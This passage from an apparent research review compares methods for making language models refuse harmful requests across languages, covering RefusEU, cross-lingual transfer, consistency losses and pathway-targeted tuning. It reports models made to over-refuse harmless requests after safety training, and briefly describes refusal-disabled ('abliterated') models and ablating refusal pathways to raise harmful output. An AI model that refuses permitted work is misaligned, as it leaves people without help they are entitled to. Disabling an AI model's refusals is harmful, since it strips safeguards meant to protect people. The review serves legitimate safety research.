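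Balanced training was clearly best for the 70B model. After English-only training, the model gave harmful responses to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after balanced training. For the 8B model, however, English-only training did better than the balanced mix, which was the worst of the four. According to the paper's text, balanced training gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but this is inconsistent with its table for 8B.

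The 70B comparison also changes both the number of languages and the number of refusals in the training data, since the balanced set was 12 times the size of the English one. A fairer test would spread 2,889 pairs over all 12 languages, about 240 each.

The starting models may also have kept traces of their original multilingual safety training, as the German results suggest. With its refusals supposedly disabled, the 8B model gave harmful responses to 75% of English requests but only 26% of German ones. The 70B model, with its refusals also disabled, wrote German responses for the dataset that were all meant to be harmful, but a reviewer who checked 100 of them judged only 57 dangerous. English training may therefore have revived refusals that the models had already learned in other languages.

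#### Answers in the wrong language

The 8B model's good results after English-only training are less impressive because it often answered in a different language from the request. It answered only 23% of Slovak requests in Slovak, 41% of Czech requests in Czech and 45% of German requests in German. The 70B model answered almost every request in the language of the request, but gave far more harmful responses in Slovak. The 8B model may have learned a cruder behavior than refusing in Slovak, such as switching to English and refusing there.

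Adding more languages to the training data didn't stop the model from answering in the wrong language. After balanced training, the 8B model answered in the right language about 68% of the time on average, the same as after English-only training and down from about 91% before either. In French, the figure was only 22%. The starting model may be part of the problem. It was a community derivative called NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, which already answered in the wrong language more often than Meta's own Llama. The training text may have contributed too. One published Slovak refusal opens with a Czech verb, an error the quality check would probably have missed because the reviewer read machine translations into English.

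An English refusal still prevents misuse, but it is little help to a Slovak speaker in crisis who can't read it.

#### Missing over-refusal tests

Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. This is a serious omission because every preferred response in their training data was a refusal, so nothing in the data discouraged the models from refusing everything.

Their test of everyday tasks gives some grounds for concern. They asked the models to rephrase sentences, give opinions and write polite requests, and a model judge scored the results from 1 to 5. In the six low-resource languages, balanced training raised the 70B model's fluency from 4.01 to 4.46 but lowered its correctness from 4.15 to 3.31. These scores don't show whether the model was politely refusing the tasks or misunderstanding them, since either could produce a fluent response that doesn't do the task.

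When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public RefusEU model on MultiJail, it gave harmful responses to 0.0% of requests on average, including in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't cover. This could mean that the safety training transfers very well to other languages, but a model that refused every request would get the same score, and their over-refusal results don't include this model.

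### When English training carries over

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that English-only preference tuning against toxicity carried over to other languages. RefusEU's 8B results are consistent with this. On one multilingual toxicity test, the 8B model produced toxic text 1.0% of the time after English-only training and 2.2% after balanced training. The 70B model's failures in Slovenian and Slovak don't fit as well, but the tasks differ. To avoid toxic text, a model mainly has to avoid a certain kind of wording. To refuse, it has to recognise what a request is for and then decline to help, and it can fail at either step.

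The choice of training language also matters. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on each language separately, always with 2,889 pairs, so dataset size can't explain the differences. Averaged over all 12 test languages, the rate of harmful responses was 2.5% after training in English, 3.5% after French, 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian. Transfer was also asymmetric, as the model trained on English gave harmful responses to 6% of Latvian requests, while the one trained on Latvian gave them to 35% of English requests. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry inside Qwen, where the English refusal direction worked in Bashkir but the Bashkir direction barely worked in English.

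Safety training in one language carried over to related languages to some extent. Training on Czech left harmful responses at 3.9% in Polish, and training on Spanish left them at 1.9% in Portuguese. But training on Slovak left them at 17.1% in Slovenian, which is also a Slavic language, so language family only roughly predicts how well the training transfers.

How much multilingual data helps also depends on the model. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, compared English-only safety training with training on English examples and their translations. In Gemma-2-9B, English-only training cut harmful responses on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding translations lowered them to 2.3%. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% with translations. (Qwen's starting rate is unclear because the paper seems to have swapped two scores, but with either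 score, English-only training didn't help on this test.) Aziz and colleagues had likewise found that calibration on one low-resource language transferred almost perfectly in Gemma. Some models may connect their languages to a common refusal mechanism better than others.

Safety training in many languages can also reduce harmful compliance in languages left out of the training. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on English and 43 other languages and tested them on 16 more. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance fell from 16.0% in both groups to 2.0% in the 43 languages and 2.1% in the 16 new ones. This is strong evidence that developers don't need safety data in every language, though it is slightly weaker than the averages suggest because some of the new languages closely resemble languages used in training, as Bosnian does Croatian. Hausa is a harder test. Harmful compliance in Hausa fell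 only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, compared with an average of 2.3% across the new languages.

### Training the languages to agree

The approaches so far all need refusals in the target language or rely on English ones transferring. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to process translations of a request alike, so that safety training in one language affects all the languages. The method needs translated requests but no translated responses.

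For each version of a request, the method takes the model's activations at the last token, passes them through a small learned projection, and scales the result to length 1. It then puts the vectors for all the languages into one matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These measure how strongly the vectors extend along each of several perpendicular directions. If all the versions lie along one line, every value except σ₁ is zero. A second term in the training loss rewards this:

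Consistency loss = −log[exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

Total loss = safety loss in one language + λ × consistency loss

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss favours σ₁, and λ sets the weight of consistency against safety. For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity c ≥ 0, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). When τ is 1, the loss falls from 0.69 for vectors at right angles, where both singular values are 1, to 0.22 for identical vectors, where they are 1.41 and 0.

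Bu and colleagues tested ten languages, including Swahili, Pashto and Kurdish. They report that the method raised safety in the other languages to about the English level and reduced the variation between them. But if the model wrongly refuses a harmless request in English, training it for agreement between languages should make it more likely to refuse the translations as well. They measured safety, consistency and exam accuracy, but not over-refusal.

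*MPO* (2025) applies a related idea to preference tuning. It trains the model to match the reward gap of its strongest language in its other languages. Reports of how well this works conflict. Miao and colleagues report that MPO cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful responses on MultiJail from 34.9% to 6.2%. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public MPO version of the same model and got 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original. The two groups used different judges and partly different languages, but even in English, Miao and colleagues put the original model at 14.6% and Neuwinger and colleagues at 1.6%. With disagreement this large, percentages from separate papers are very little help in judging which remedy is better.

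#### Shared safety pathways

Miao and colleagues' own method changes only the parts of a model that seem to produce refusals. It has four steps:

1. For each language, find the individual units, or neurons, that contribute to refusing harmful requests but not to answering ordinary ones.
2. Link neurons in neighbouring layers into pathways if they tend to be active together, or if changing one changes the next.
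3. Find the pathways that English shares with each other language.
4. Train on English refusals and their translations, but update only the parameters on the English pathways, which make up less than 1% of the model.

The shared pathways matter for refusal. Replacing their activations with the averages from harmless requests raised the rate of harmful responses to a translated version of AdvBench from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways changed almost nothing.

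After training, Llama's rate of harmful responses to the translated AdvBench fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. The method also worked for languages missing from the training data. When the researchers left out one of five languages at a time, Gemma's rate of harmful responses to MultiJail in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average.

It is less clear that targeting the pathways caused the improvement. In a comparison over 12 languages, updating all of Llama's parameters cut harmful responses to the translated AdvBench from 20.9% to 0.7%. Updating only the pathways cut them to 0.9%, and updating random pathways cut them to 1.6%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore seems to have come from the translated examples. Targeting the pathways made a large difference in Qwen3-8B, where harmful responses on MultiJail fell to 8.3%, compared with about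 24% for the alternatives.

Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3-8B, which is about ten more refusals. That increase is small enough to accept, but XSTest is in English, and new refusals of harmless requests are most likely in the languages that the training changed most. The researchers also found that the models refused fewer than 0.6% of multilingual exam questions. Few exam questions look harmful, so this shows only that the models had not started refusing indiscriminately.

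### Whether the repair has to start in pretraining

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argue from a review of 207 studies that safety tuning can't fix the problem by itself. They base this on the reward models that guide RLHF, which pick the better of two responses 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than guessing.

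If that is right, RLHF has no useful signal to learn from in those languages. Out of 100 comparisons at 65% accuracy, 65 push the model in the right direction and 35 in the wrong one, for a net 30. At 50%, they cancel out, so more data or computing power wouldn't help. Lucas and colleagues conclude that developers have to build safety in earlier, during pretraining.

As Lucas and colleagues acknowledge, the figures come mainly from a single 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, and other researchers should replicate them. Lucas and colleagues also attribute the same Javanese example to GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, citing the Shen study both times.

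Even if the figures are right, they apply to training that uses a separate reward model, which supervised fine-tuning and DPO on existing preference pairs don't need. Miao and colleagues cut harmful responses in Swahili and Bengali with supervised fine-tuning. Neuwinger and colleagues cut Apertus-8B's harmful compliance in Amharic from 31.8% to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Aziz and colleagues improved selectivity without changing the model's weights, by calibrating with only 32 examples per class in the target language.

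Some of the paper's own evidence supports changing safety tuning at least as much as changing pretraining. Before safety tuning, Llama 2 gave harmful responses at similar rates in high-resource and low-resource languages (77.4% and 80.4%). After tuning, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so most of the gap appeared during tuning. In a new experiment, the researchers tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 English dialects. Accuracy averaged 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. The researchers stress that after fine-tuning on dialect examples, a difference of about 6 points in missed harm remained for speakers of six dialects, but the average accuracy gap fell from nearly 16 points to 0.2 points or less.

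The remedy they propose, safety context distillation, has the same problem. They describe it as a pretraining method that reduces harm by 78% to 89%, and credit the result to Üstün and colleagues' 2024 work on the Aya model. That project fine-tuned an already pretrained model, so its success seems to support repairing models after pretraining.

A narrower version of the objection is well supported. Refusal examples can't do much for a model that can barely use a language. A judge in Azime and colleagues' study gave Llama-3.1-8B's responses 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in the ten African languages, compared with 74.1 in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 in the African languages and 99.0 in English. Many of the weaker models' apparent refusals were deflections.

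Fine-tuning on AFRIGUARD had mixed results. It moved Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, from deflections towards real refusals. It did the same for a small Qwen model adapted to African languages, but only when the training examples were plain prompts and responses. When the examples also included whether a prompt was safe and what kind of risk it posed, the Qwen model handled requests worse, even in English.

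More training can even increase harmful compliance by improving a model's ability to write in a language. After Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B, its harmful compliance in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was one of the training languages and the rate fell in almost every other language. The Amharic rate may have started low because the model couldn't write usable Amharic, a problem the training partly fixed.

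### New over-refusal and lost ability

Neuwinger and colleagues give the fullest account of the drawbacks of multilingual safety training. They first used supervised fine-tuning on refusals, harmless requests with helpful answers, and general instructions, then applied DPO. The table shows percentages for the original model, the fine-tuned model, and the model after DPO. The first two columns are averages over languages other than English, using requests based on HarmBench. The last is accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics in English.

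| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning increased over-refusal in three of the four models, and DPO then lowered it in all four. Both Apertus models ended with less over-refusal and less harmful compliance than they started with. Olmo's harmful compliance fell by 19 points, but its over-refusal rose by 17.

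The researchers built the DPO pairs from responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. DPO helped here because about 91% of these pairs concerned harmless requests and marked a helpful answer as better than a refusal. In RefusEU, every pair marked the refusal as better. DPO can therefore reduce or increase over-refusal, depending on the data.

The over-refusal figures may be too high. When native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample of the prompts, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes may have been reasonable. Mislabeling can't easily explain the increase in Olmo's over-refusals, though, because the original model answered nearly all of the same prompts.

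Llama's loss of more than 15 points in mathematics is harder to dismiss, and DPO recovered almost none of it. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions in their training mixture and the aggressive fine-tuning caused the loss. The refusals may not be the cause, since Miao and colleagues' more limited updates left mathematics scores about the same.

### Harms that translation leaves out

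Testing a model only on translations of generic requests can also miss many failures, even if it gives a similar failure rate to testing with local references. Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic harmful requests with versions that named local groups, institutions or events but were otherwise worded the same. Both versions elicited harmful behaviour about equally often, but only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours elicited by either version appeared with both.

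Including local examples in the training data seems to help. It cut Llama's harmful compliance on local requests from 14.0% to 0.7% in the training languages and from 10.5% to 1.3% in languages left out of that training. But a model chose the local names and other models checked them. Speakers later reviewed a sample in only 11 languages, with one or two people for each. A slur or euphemism that none of the models could recognize would be missing from both the training data and the test.
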